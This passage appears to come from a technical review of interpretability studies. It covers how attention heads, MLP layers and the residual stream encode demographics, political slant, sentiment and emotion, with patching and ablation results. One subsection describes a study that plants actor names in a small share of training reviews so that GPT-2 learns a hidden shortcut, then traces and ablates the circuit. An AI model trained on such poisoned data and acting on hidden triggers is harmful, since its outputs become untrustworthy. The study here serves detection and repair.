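One of these is L11 H16 (counting from zero), in the twelfth of 32 blocks. Its fidelity was between 0.33 and 0.67 in all six types. Robbani noticed it because it kept appearing among the top ten, so its selection was not entirely independent of the results. Part of its score comes from the wording of the prompts. A small sentence encoder that saw only phrases such as "Democrat" or "30–49" reached 0.21 to 0.64. After Robbani controlled for this, the head's fidelity was still 0.35 to 0.59 in five types. In the sixth, race and religion, it was 0.23, which was not statistically significant.

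Robbani then repeated the measurements in Qwen3-8B-Base and two versions of it trained further to simulate people. The best head again beat the best point in the residual stream in all six types, but these scores are partly due to luck because they were selected for being the highest. When the heads' held-out scores in Qwen3-8B-Base are compared with the stream's uncorrected scores, the heads lead by more than 0.05 in only two types. This comparison understates the heads' lead because it corrects only their scores for selection, so the true lead probably lies between the two results.

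### Faithful locations and the model's answers

Robbani also tested whether the model's answers depend on the faithful locations, by having it answer survey questions as a member of each group. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of their average error, so there was little effect to trace.

In the main patching experiment, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer, at the token that states the identity, with those from another group. Robbani then measured how far the predicted answers moved towards the second group's real answers. The experiment covered every layer and all six types, with 12 pairs of groups per type.

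Only one effect, in block 12 for race and ideology, survived correction for multiple tests. Race and ideology had the second-lowest fidelity of any type (0.30) by the estimate Robbani used here. Age and party had the highest (0.63), but none of their effects survived. Patching head 16 alone never reliably moved the answers in the right direction. For race and religion, it did worse in all 12 pairs than patching a random head.

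In this experiment, then, the faithful locations are not the ones the output depends on. The mismatch remained when Robbani measured fidelity on prompts followed by a question, rather than on prompts without one. Fidelity fell in five of the six types, from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, and the new values predicted the effect of patching just as poorly (a correlation of 0.03). But six types are very few for a correlation, and a patch to one layer would miss information that several layers hold in parallel. Robbani patched only heads, and only in Mistral-7B, so the experiment does not show whether the answers depend more on MLP layers.

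A probe trained on a faithful head can also score well for the wrong reason. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang) reports that probing a model's activations matched the real answers of demographic groups 52% to 66% better than the model's outputs did. Robbani also found that a probe on head 16 came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. However, averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate than any probe. The probes also recovered almost nothing about which groups agreed more with a given question, so the gain came mostly from information about the question, with hardly any from information about the group.

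### Single components that beat the full model

In *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) compared components on sentiment and topic without training any probes. They gave four models a prompt with four labelled examples and a new text to classify, then split the score of each possible label into the direct contributions of every head and MLP layer. If a head adds 0.8 to the score of "positive" and 0.3 to that of "negative", it counts as predicting "positive". This let them calculate an accuracy for each component as if it were the whole model.

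For sentiment they used SST-2, the film review dataset from the previous section. For topic they used AG News, whose articles are about world news, sports, business or technology. Each test set had 2,000 texts, and the accuracies are averages over 15 prompts. The last two columns show how well the best component on SST-2 did on Yelp reviews, which played no part in its selection:

| Model | SST-2: full model | SST-2: best component | AG News: full model | AG News: best component | Yelp: full model | Yelp: component chosen on SST-2 |
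|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 75.8% | 91.7% | 70.0% | 80.8% | 84.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 89.0% | 92.5% | 70.8% | 84.6% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 90.1% | 91.9% | 83.0% | 83.7% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.4% | 92.3% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 97.8% | 95.9% |

One component of Llama-2-7B scored 16 points higher on sentiment than the full model. The differences were much smaller in the stronger models, and on AG News the full Llama-3-8B was better than any single component. Chang and colleagues chose the best component on the same texts they used to score it. With about a thousand candidates, this could account for a lead of one or two points, but not 16. On Yelp, where they removed this advantage, only Llama-2-7B still had a component clearly ahead of the full model.

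The stream may still have held the information. Many components each favour one label whatever the text, and together they can push the total towards one label. In Llama-2-7B, they made up 38% of all components on SST-2. Chang and colleagues compared two ways to correct the model using 24 labelled examples. On SST-2, adjusting only the final label probabilities raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.6%, while learning a separate weight for each component raised it to 90.6%. Most of the deficit in sentiment was therefore a bias in the final answer. On AG News, the same corrections raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% and 88.1% respectively, so the weighting of components mattered more for topic.

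Small changes to the prompt affected the full model far more than its components. For example, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 39% with one AG News prompt and 89% with another that differed only slightly, but the accuracies of its components under the two prompts had a correlation of 0.81.

Even components with very low accuracy can encode sentiment. On SST-2, the worst one in Llama-2-7B was right only 12% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It must therefore distinguish positive from negative reviews but add to the score of the wrong label. Reversing its answers would give 88% accuracy. Chang and colleagues found that three of the five worst heads attend to the labels in the prompt's examples. The more such a head attended to "positive", the more it lowered the score of that word.

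Chang and colleagues ran two checks on whether the best-scoring components matter. In a copy of Llama-2-7B with random weights, the best component scored only 55% on SST-2. In the trained model, removing the 50 best components (about 5% of the total) reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 53.4% on SST-2 and from 70.0% to 26.8% on AG News, close to chance in both cases. Removing the 50 worst changed accuracy by less than four points. Unlike in Robbani's experiment, the high-scoring components were also needed for the task. This may be because Chang and colleagues scored each component by what it adds to the answer, so a high score already reflects one route to the output. Fidelity, the measure in Robbani's experiment, can be high for a direction that no later component uses.

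The accuracies in the table pool heads and MLP layers, so they don't show which kind of component predicts sentiment or topic better. Because 97% of the components in Llama-2-7B are heads, the most accurate component would usually be a head even if the two kinds were equally good.

### Political slant in individual heads

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on each attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, which have 1,024 heads each. They prompted the models for statements by 552 named US politicians, everyone in their data on the 2019–2021 Congress. The probes predicted each politician's position on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), which political scientists derive from voting records. The researchers trained the probes on half the politicians and tested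 them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

The best heads had rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.86 with the true positions. They were in layers 15 and 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, and in layer 24 in Vicuna. When the researchers shuffled the positions, the best correlation was about 0.15, roughly what the best of 1,024 useless probes would reach by chance.

Much of the 0.85 correlation may reflect party membership alone. If two parties are equally large and their positions do not overlap, a predictor that gives every member of a party the same value has a rank correlation of 0.87. The result is therefore weak evidence that heads distinguish moderates from hardliners within a party.

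Political slant can be read from individual heads, but the information is also spread beyond any small group of them. In Llama-2-7b-chat, averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads gave 0.870. Averaging the best 512, half of the model's heads, still gave 0.848, which is almost as good as the single best head.

As with Robbani's prompts, the model had to recall facts about a name, because it had no passage to read for slant. Kim and colleagues also used the probes from the best 32 heads, without retraining, to rank 400 news outlets by slant, again from their names, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. They then applied a probe to essays as Mistral wrote them, and it scored arguments for immigration as liberal and arguments against it as conservative. The essay test comes closest to measuring an attribute of the text, but they showed the result only through examples.

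Some heads that predict slant are more useful than others for changing it. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the seventh most predictive head was in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.84. Adding the slant direction to heads in earlier layers changed the slant of the essays, but adding it to heads in layers 22 to 32 had almost no effect.

Kim and colleagues did not probe MLP outputs or the residual stream, so their study cannot show that heads are the better place to look. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, searched for a partisan direction by layer instead of by head and found it easiest to read in the deepest layer. The two results need not conflict, because the stream keeps what heads in the middle layers add to it. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that probes on heads, MLP outputs and the residual stream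 all peaked in the middle layers.

### Whole attention layers against MLP layers

Each block has one MLP output and one summed output from its attention heads, and the two have the same number of dimensions, so comparing them avoids the problems of size and selection. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) made this comparison in *For What Reason?*, using activation patching in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The models had to choose "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "Lena studied hard, yet she was ___ to pass the exam." Replacing "yet" with "so" changes the right answer from "unable" to "able".

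In Llama, patching the attention output affected the answer in early to middle layers at the word "so" or "yet", and in somewhat later layers at the last token. Patching MLP outputs had little effect in any layer. The task tested a relation between two clauses rather than an attribute of a whole passage, and the test set had only 30 items. The result at the last token also follows partly from the architecture, since only attention can bring the conjunction's meaning there. Several MLP layers could still contribute together, because they were patched one at a time and the others could compensate.

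## Patching and ablation experiments on sentiment

Many intervention studies of sentiment build on Tigges and colleagues (2023), who looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models. They then patched and ablated this direction to test whether the models use it. The models had between 85 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

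### Five ways to find the direction

They filled their film review template with about 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. From these activations they computed a direction in each layer by five methods:

- **Difference in means** and **logistic regression**, both described earlier, use the labels.
- **K-means** sorts the activations into two clusters without seeing the labels, then subtracts one cluster's centre from the other's.
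- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the direction along which the activations vary most, also without labels.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

DAS is the only one that uses the model's output. The other four look only at activations.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the lowest cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was 0.73 (DAS and K-means). A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. K-means and PCA found nearly the same direction as the other three methods without using labels, so sentiment must be one of the largest differences among these adjectives' activations.

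The directions also picked out sentiment in ordinary web text. The researchers took the tokens with the most extreme values along each direction and had GPT-4 classify them as positive or negative. GPT-4's classification matched the direction's for 78% to 89% of the tokens, depending on the method.

### Patching along the direction

To test whether the model uses the direction, they paired texts of opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the activation along the direction, one layer at a time. A flip means that the swap made the model rank the opposite answer higher. They did this on the template and on real phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the collection of film reviews from which SST-2 is derived. They kept SST phrases that Pythia-1.4B classified correctly and formed 460 pairs, matching the two phrases in each pair by number of tokens.

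| Method | Cosine with difference in means (GPT-2 small) | Template answers flipped (Pythia-1.4B) | SST answers flipped (Pythia-1.4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.87 | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 1 | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0% | 0.6% |

Each flip rate comes from the best layer, so all are somewhat too high. Even so, every method did far better than a random direction, so a direction learned from a few dozen adjectives in one template has some effect on how the model judges real reviews. But four of the five methods flipped fewer than one in five of the model's answers on those reviews.

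The directions transferred best to SST near the middle of the model. Another test with GPT-2 small suggests that this may be because the middle layers represent sentiment in a form less tied to one kind of word. At the embedding, before any layer has run, the K-means clusters already sorted new adjectives perfectly. On sentences about a traveller whose mood depends on an adverb, the same clusters did no better than chance at the embedding, reached 84% after layer 6 of 12, and fell to 32% after the last layer. In GPT-2 medium, they reached 95% after layer 11 of 24. Last-token probes also read sentiment best near the middle layers.

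### Learned directions that overfit

DAS flipped three times as many real answers as any other method. It may have found a better estimate of the direction the model uses. However, because DAS searches for whatever changes the answer, it can also find a direction the model does not normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen, using a network with three hidden units. In one such network, an input x produces the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero. Let x be 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. A positive text then gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while a negative one gives (−1, 0, −1) and an output of −1. Patching the positive text along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives

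(1, 0, 1) − (½, ½, 0) − (½, ½, 0) = (0, −1, 1)

and an output of 2·(−1) + 1 = −1. The patch flips the answer perfectly, although neither unit in u has any role in the network's normal computation. The first unit supplies a difference between the two texts, and the patch transfers this difference to the second, dormant unit.

One check proposed in that work is to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. Here that leaves (0, 1, 0), and patching along it has no effect because the second unit is zero for both texts. Another check is to patch the component's whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from a name-prediction task. Patching along a learned direction in an MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer gave −8% on the same scale, a small change the wrong way. The paper also notes a reply by other researchers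 that such effects can still be meaningful.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report the simpler methods as a check. Their results show some signs of overfitting. DAS scored 110% on the template, on a scale where 100% means that the patched model answers as it would for the opposite text. With three dimensions instead of one, its flip rate on SST fell from 53.5% to 39.4%, while its effect on the template stayed about the same. The lower figures from the other methods are therefore a safer estimate of a single direction's effect in one layer.

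### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

Next, they traced which components carry sentiment to the last token, using path patching. In ordinary activation patching, every later component receives the changed activation. In path patching, only a chosen receiver does, such as one head or the final output, so researchers can follow a particular route through the model. They started from the final output and kept the heads whose patching reduced the logit difference by at least 5%. They then repeated the search with two of those heads as receivers, and again with lower thresholds. This gave a circuit of nine heads for the film review template:

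| Role | Heads | Read mainly from | Write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the sentiment | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | adjective and verb | second "movie" |
| Read the stored sentiment | 8.5, 9.2, 9.10 | second "movie"; 9.2 also the adjective | last token |
| Read the words directly | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | adjective and verb | last token |

Each head's name is its layer number followed by its head number, both counted from zero, so all nine heads are in the upper half of the model. The storing step has a modest effect in this short prompt. Patching the route from 7.1 and 7.5 through 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4% respectively.

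Patching the circuit's activations at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of the answers and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the component along the sentiment direction flipped 58% and reduced the logit difference by 55%. The direction thus accounts for nearly three quarters of the circuit's effect on the logit difference, but these heads also use other information from the sentiment words.

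### Sentiment stored at commas

Pythia-2.8B relied more on information stored at intermediate tokens in a harder task. In these prompts, one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Some heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and wrote to the later mention of "John" and to the word "feels". Later heads read from those two tokens to produce the answer.

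The researchers measured how much information passes through the commas by patching the vectors that attention heads copy from each position. They kept the attention weights fixed because the model could otherwise have stopped attending to the commas. Patching the whole phrase reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%. So in this task about half the effect passes through the commas.

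The sentiment stored at full stops also mattered more when more text followed them. Each preference in the prompts ended with a full stop, and irrelevant text was inserted after it. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. This ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

Their best-known figures come from ablations on real reviews. They chose SST reviews that contain at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, and chance was 50%. They used directional ablation to remove the part of the activation along the DAS direction in every layer.

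| What they removed | Accuracy afterwards | Share of the 50 points above chance that was lost | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% | 38/50 = 76% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | 18/50 = 36% | 18% |
| Whole activation (set to its average), commas only | 81% | 19/50 = 38% | 17% |
| Random directions, all tokens | over 99% | under 2% | under 1% |

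*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, the version published by Hollinsworth, Tigges and Geiger (2024), also reports the 62% and 82%. Both versions describe the effect at commas as close to half of the total. That is true for accuracy (18 of 38 points), but by logit difference the effect is only about a quarter of the total (18 of 71). Accuracy changes only when a review's classification flips between positive and negative, so the logit difference is probably the better measure of how much sentiment information the commas hold.

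The experiment in the third row of the table does not depend on DAS. Replacing the entire activation at the commas had almost the same effect as removing one direction there, so overfitting cannot explain the result at the commas. Most of what the commas contribute to this task seems to lie along that direction.

Removing the direction in every layer still left the model 12 points above chance. Later components could not restore the direction, but they could use sentiment information in other directions.

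### Punctuation in other models

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether other models also store information at punctuation. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time, to see whether the model needs them. They also kept only those activations and set all the others to zero, to see whether they are enough on their own.

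Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in DeepSeek and none in Gemma. Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark in the last five layers. In the example, the question mark ends the prompt, where a model gives its answer, so an ordinary word there would probably also hold the necessary information.

The results for full stops are closer to what Tigges and colleagues found. In GPT-2, full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers. Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the activations at the first full stop between two prompts. When they did this at layer 4 in DeepSeek, the model answered according to the other prompt about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

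Storage at punctuation therefore appears to vary between models. These experiments are limited evidence about sentiment because the task was logical reasoning. Setting nearly every token to zero also produces activations that never occur in normal use. In layer 4 of GPT-2, for example, the question mark alone was enough for high accuracy, but accuracy fell as the researchers restored more other tokens while keeping the full stops at zero.

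### Negation and the MLP layers

The nine-head circuit provides little evidence about MLP layers. Tigges and colleagues state that they studied attention heads almost exclusively. Their template also requires little computation from MLP layers, because an adjective like "horrible" is already negative in the embedding and nothing in the template reverses it. In their patching experiments, the circuit did not depend on what other components wrote at the adjective and verb.

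Negation requires more processing. The researchers found several MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that write strongly along the sentiment direction in negated phrases. One in layer 3 becomes active at "hesitate" in "I would not hesitate", but not in "I would always hesitate". Its input comes partly from a head in layer 1 that attends from "hesitate" back to "not", and partly from the MLP in layer 2. Another neuron, in layer 6, responds to "but" after "not bad". The first case fits the division of labour between heads and MLP layers that the architecture suggests. The researchers call these examples anecdotal.

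Two later studies of GPT-2 had conflicting results on which layers process negation. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched each of the 12 layers on 8,000 pairs of sentences that differed in ways such as negation, sarcasm or intensity. Changes to single sentiment words had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3. Simple negation and sarcasm had the largest effect in layer 11, the last one, and no type of change peaked in layers 4 to 7. By contrast, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found that the heads that most influenced negation were mostly in layers 4 to 6, with weaker or mixed effects later.

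Much of this difference may come from what each study patched and how it measured the result. Hatua measured sentiment with a probe on the final layer. A patch in layer 11 goes almost straight to that probe, so it should have a large effect regardless of where the model processes negation. Similarly, patching a sentiment word works best in early layers because heads have copied the information elsewhere by the later ones. The other study patched the output of attention at the last token, which isolates what each layer's attention adds there. Its result is better evidence about where heads bring in the negation, but it doesn't show what the MLP layers do with it.

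### Rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment

Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, compared heads and MLP layers more directly. They gave GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is" and measured the difference between the scores for "bad" and "good". They tracked this difference through each model by applying its final matrix to the residual stream after every attention and MLP layer.

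In GPT-2, the successful and failed prompts began to diverge around layer 6. From that layer on, MLP layers mostly pushed towards "bad" and attention layers mostly towards "good". The attention in layer 7 was an exception, mainly because of head 7.5. In the example prompt, this head gave 57% of its attention at the last token to the word "Negative" and raised the score of "bad". Heads 10.1 and 10.4 gave 54% and 39% of their attention to "good" and raised its score. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these two heads preserve the original sentiment and compete with the components that change it.

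It is less clear that these heads preserve sentiment itself. In another version of the task, the prompt ended in "This movie is not", so the right answer was "good", and heads 10.1 and 10.4 helped instead of hindering. They favoured the original word whether it made the new sentence positive or negative, as a head that simply copies words would also do.

Heads 7.5, 10.1 and 10.4 all belong to the nine-head circuit described by Tigges and colleagues. In the film review template, 10.1 and 10.4 attend to the sentiment words and help the model predict a verdict with the same sentiment. They seem to do much the same in the rewriting task, where the word with matching sentiment is the wrong answer. Head 7.5 attends to the adjective and verb in the film review template and to the label in the rewriting task, so it may carry sentiment from whichever words express it.

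To study the MLP layers, Nguyen and colleagues used transcoders, wider networks that imitate an MLP layer but have more interpretable units, only a few of which are active at a time. At the word "Negative", the first MLP layer activates a unit associated with negative words. Head 7.5 carries this information to the last token, where MLP layers 8 and 9 use it to favour "bad". Other heads supply the original word so the model can find its opposite. In Pythia and Llama, attention seemed to play a larger part in this. The researchers intervened only on heads, so their evidence about MLP layers comes from adding up contributions.

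The intervention used a factor α to scale the vector that a head copies from a chosen position. Amplifying head 7.5 at "Negative" made the model choose the right word more often, as did reversing head 10.1 with a negative α. Doing both at once worked no better than amplifying 7.5 alone, because a change in layer 7 also alters the input to the heads in layer 10. Adding the separately measured effects of two heads therefore doesn't reliably predict their combined effect.

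They also tested this on whole sentences from SST-2, which GPT-2 had to rewrite with the opposite sentiment. Without intervention, GPT-2 succeeded less than half the time. Amplifying head 7.5 raised the success rate to over 90%, while the number of words changed stayed within 10% of the baseline. They could not test head 10.1 this way because the position of the original sentiment word varies between sentences.

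These results show that the head can control the output, but they are a poor measure of how much it normally contributes, because the researchers tried values of α up to 1,024, and activations that large do not occur when the model runs without intervention.

### Heads that react to actors' names

A component can push a model towards "positive" or "negative" without representing the sentiment of the text. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) deliberately created such a case in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, where they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted the name of an actor who appeared only in positive reviews or only in negative ones. In one version, they used Morgan Freeman for the positive reviews and Adam Sandler for the negative ones.

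The model learned to rely on these names. Averaged over four training runs, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the bad actor's name replaced the original, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when the good actor's name did.

Path patching found that the names affect the answer mainly through head 11.2, and to a lesser extent through 10.10 and 10.6. No MLP layer had a significant direct effect, so comparing only direct contributions to the output would have missed these layers. But when the researchers patched the inputs to the three heads, they found that most of the information came from MLP layers, particularly the first. Their explanation is that the MLP layers retrieve information about the actor at the position of the name, and the heads carry it to the last token, where it favors one label.

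They then ran the model on reviews with a random name and inserted only this circuit's activations from the same reviews with the bad actor's name. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so other components must account for the rest.

Ablating the heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point, which suggests that the model classifies normal reviews largely without these heads.

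A small effect from ablation can also mean that later components compensate for the removed part. For example, if a head adds 1 to the score of "positive" and later heads add an extra 0.8 when it is removed, the score falls by only 0.2, and the head looks unimportant. Eshuijs and colleagues mention this possibility, but it is probably not the main explanation here, because head 11.2 is in the last block and only one MLP layer follows it.

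None of the three heads belongs to the nine-head circuit, although the models differ in that one had further training. The study shows why accuracy alone is not enough evidence that a head encodes sentiment. A head that responds to actors' names would predict sentiment well on reviews like those in the training set, and the only way to detect the problem is to test it on texts where the name and the sentiment conflict.

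### What a single direction leaves out

Tigges and colleagues concluded that a single direction mostly captures sentiment. Sentiment may involve more than that, since the direction flipped at most about half of the answers on real phrases. They also suspected that the direction might split into several more specific ones. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a sentiment direction carries over to other settings, but that treating sentiment as a straight line is only an approximation.

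Du and colleagues compared paired texts describing good and bad versions of the same event, which rules out differences in topic that could otherwise look like differences in sentiment. They estimated the shared direction from 155 events and tested it on 33 others, in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

This direction accounts for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference, so removing it leaves a vector with 83% to 91% of the original length.

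The remaining differences were partly systematic. Assigning each one to the tone whose average it most resembled gave an accuracy 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of results with shuffled labels, depending on the model and pooling method. For audience, the margin was 5 to 33 points. The change from negative to positive therefore looks different in a formal text than in a casual one. Some of this may be due to vocabulary, since a formal complaint about "unnecessary delays" and a casual one about having to wait use different words for the same bad outcome.

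Information about tone was concentrated in a few dimensions. Removing a three-dimensional subspace reduced three measures of how well the tones can be told apart to an average of 46% to 54% of their original values. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. This ablation measured only activations, so it does not show whether the model uses the subspace.

A steering experiment with Llama gives some evidence that the model's tone can change while its sentiment stays the same, at least in single sentences about everyday events. At layer 20 of 32, the researchers added a direction for one tone, after removing its component along the sentiment direction, while the prompt asked for a different tone. In blind comparisons with four kinds of control, including unsteered text and text steered in a random direction, GPT-4o judged the steered text closer to the added tone in 564 of 608 cases. The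 outcome stayed positive or negative as requested in 150 of 152 texts.

These results are compatible with the earlier ablations, because the two studies measured different things. Tigges and colleagues measured how much a model's answer to a question about sentiment depends on one direction, and found that Pythia-2.8B's answer depends mostly on it. Du and colleagues measured how much of the difference between a positive and a negative text lies along one direction, and found that most of it lies elsewhere. A model can choose between "positive" and "negative" without using the rest of that difference, but it probably needs it to write the next sentence of a formal complaint.

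## Patching and ablation experiments on emotion

A model can recognise an emotion in a text, for example by answering "sadness" after an account of a dog's death, or express an emotion in the text it writes. A good answer often requires only one of these. When a user writes in a panic, for instance, the model should recognise the fear but reply calmly.

The two tasks also differ in where the emotion comes from and what it affects. In recognition, the evidence may be spread over a whole passage, and the output is a single word. In expression, the emotion may come from one word in the instructions, such as "anger" in "reply in anger", and has to affect the wording of the whole reply. So a component that matters for one task may not matter for the other.

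### Recognising an emotion in a short account

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) studies emotion recognition in ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. It applies the same experiments to attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, so the results for the three can be compared directly.

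The texts came from crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,800 short accounts of events that made the writers feel a particular emotion. There are 13 labels, including "neutral". "A housemate came at me with a knife" is an example of fear, and "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is one of pride. The prompt contained two worked examples and ended in "Answer:", so the model's next token should be the emotion. The researchers compared only the scores of the 13 labels.

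The models agreed with the writer's own label at least about 40% of the time. Other people who read the accounts agree with it about 50% of the time, and guessing gives about 7%. Tak and colleagues kept only the texts that a model labelled correctly, at least 2,700 for each model. This makes patching easier to interpret, but the true label and the model's answer are then always the same. A probe in a late layer could therefore score well just by detecting the answer the model is about to give.

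They trained linear probes at the last token. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on the residual stream rose until layer 10 of 16 and then levelled off, and the other models also levelled off around the middle layers. Accuracy on MLP outputs closely followed accuracy on the residual stream, while accuracy on attention outputs varied more from layer to layer. A probe with one hidden layer did much better than the linear one in early layers, so those layers already contained some information about the emotion that a linear probe could not extract. Its accuracy also peaked around layer 10.

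### Why late patches to the residual stream always work

Tak and colleagues also patched activations between texts with different emotions, at the last token and over a window of five consecutive layers. A patch succeeded if the model's answer changed to the other text's emotion.

In the residual stream, patches in early layers had no effect. From about layer 10 in Llama 3.2 1B they succeeded most of the time, and this continued up to the last layer. It would be a mistake to conclude that the late layers hold or process emotion. Suppose that a single attention head in layer 10 does all the work, by reading the emotion from the passage and adding it to the last token. The model is processing a sad text, and the patch comes from a joyful one:

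| Layer patched | Answer after patching the residual stream | Answer after patching the attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | sadness | sadness |
| 10 | joy | joy |
| 15 | joy | sadness |

At layer 5, neither patch works, because the head in layer 10 still reads the sad text. At layer 15, the stream patch works even though nothing relevant happens in that layer, because it copies the whole stream, including what the head added five layers earlier. The same would happen with any attribute that affects the answer.

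The only informative part of the curve is the point where it rises. This shows by which layer the necessary information has reached the last token, but not which component supplied it. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that success in the final layers is expected, but find it remarkable that the success rate is already stable from the middle layers on. In this example, however, it would be stable from layer 10 on for the same reason.

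### Attention and MLP patches in the middle layers

Patching component outputs can localise the effect better, because each output contains only what one layer adds. In Llama 3.2 1B, attention patches succeeded at layers 9 to 11, and MLP patches succeeded in slightly later layers. Neither worked well in the final layers, and the other nine models showed a similar pattern. Tak and colleagues suggest that a few attention layers collect emotional information from the text and add it to the last token, where the following MLP layers process it.

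The width of the window limits how precise this result is. Each layer number refers to the middle of a window, and five-layer windows centred on layers 9, 10 and 11 all contain layers 9 to 11, so the patches can't show which of the three matters most. In the smallest model, five layers are nearly a third of the network. When the researchers tried narrower windows in Llama 3.2 1B, patches succeeded less often, although layer 10 remained the best place to patch. Larger models needed wider windows. This suggests that the information reaches the last token through several neighbouring layers.

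Ablation gave clearer results. The researchers set one layer's attention or MLP output at the last token to zero, or replaced it with a random vector of the same length. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy dropped clearly when they did this to the attention output of layer 10, and much less with the MLP output. After layer 10, removing a layer's attention output made little difference, even when they removed it at every token at once. The attention weights were consistent with these results, as layer 9 was the first in which the last token attended mainly to emotionally important words.

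These results are better evidence of when information about the emotion reaches the last token than of which component derives it, because a head in layer 10 may only copy what an MLP layer has already derived at a word such as "knife". Tak and colleagues also intervened on the four tokens before the last one and found no comparable effect, but most of the account comes before those four tokens.

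The control task was to give the first word of each text instead of its emotion. Attention patches worked best in the final layers for this task, so layers 9 to 11 are not where every answer reaches the last token. However, copying a word is much simpler than judging a text, so a task such as naming the topic would be a closer comparison.

A steering experiment on Llama 3.2 1B pointed to the same depth. In psychology, an "appraisal" is a person's evaluation of an event, such as how pleasant it was or who was responsible. Tak and colleagues used the dataset's appraisal ratings to train a probe for each appraisal, then used the probe's weights as a steering direction. When they added the pleasantness direction at layer 9, the model answered "joy" and "pride" more often. Adding the direction for other people's responsibility led to more "anger", and subtracting it led to more "guilt". Steering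 in early layers changed the answers in ways that made little psychological sense, and steering in late layers changed them much less.

### A second study with different patching results

In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) re-examined the claim about attention and MLP layers. Their probing results agree with those of Tak and colleagues, but their patching results differ. They patched Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which Tak and colleagues had also used, with the same two worked examples in the prompt and a five-layer window. Patching attention or MLP outputs rarely switched the model's answer to the emotion of the other text. Only patching the residual stream did so reliably.

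Their datasets included crowd-enVENT, so a difference in texts can't fully explain the conflict. The results may differ because Tak and colleagues excluded texts that the model had labelled wrongly, whereas Maheswaran and Desarkar mention no such filter for patching. A patch cannot transfer an emotion that the model failed to recognise. Model size may also matter, since the most detailed evidence for the middle attention layers comes from Llama 3.2 1B, and Maheswaran and Desarkar report patching results only for the two larger models. So far, the claim has good support in one small model but is disputed in larger ones.

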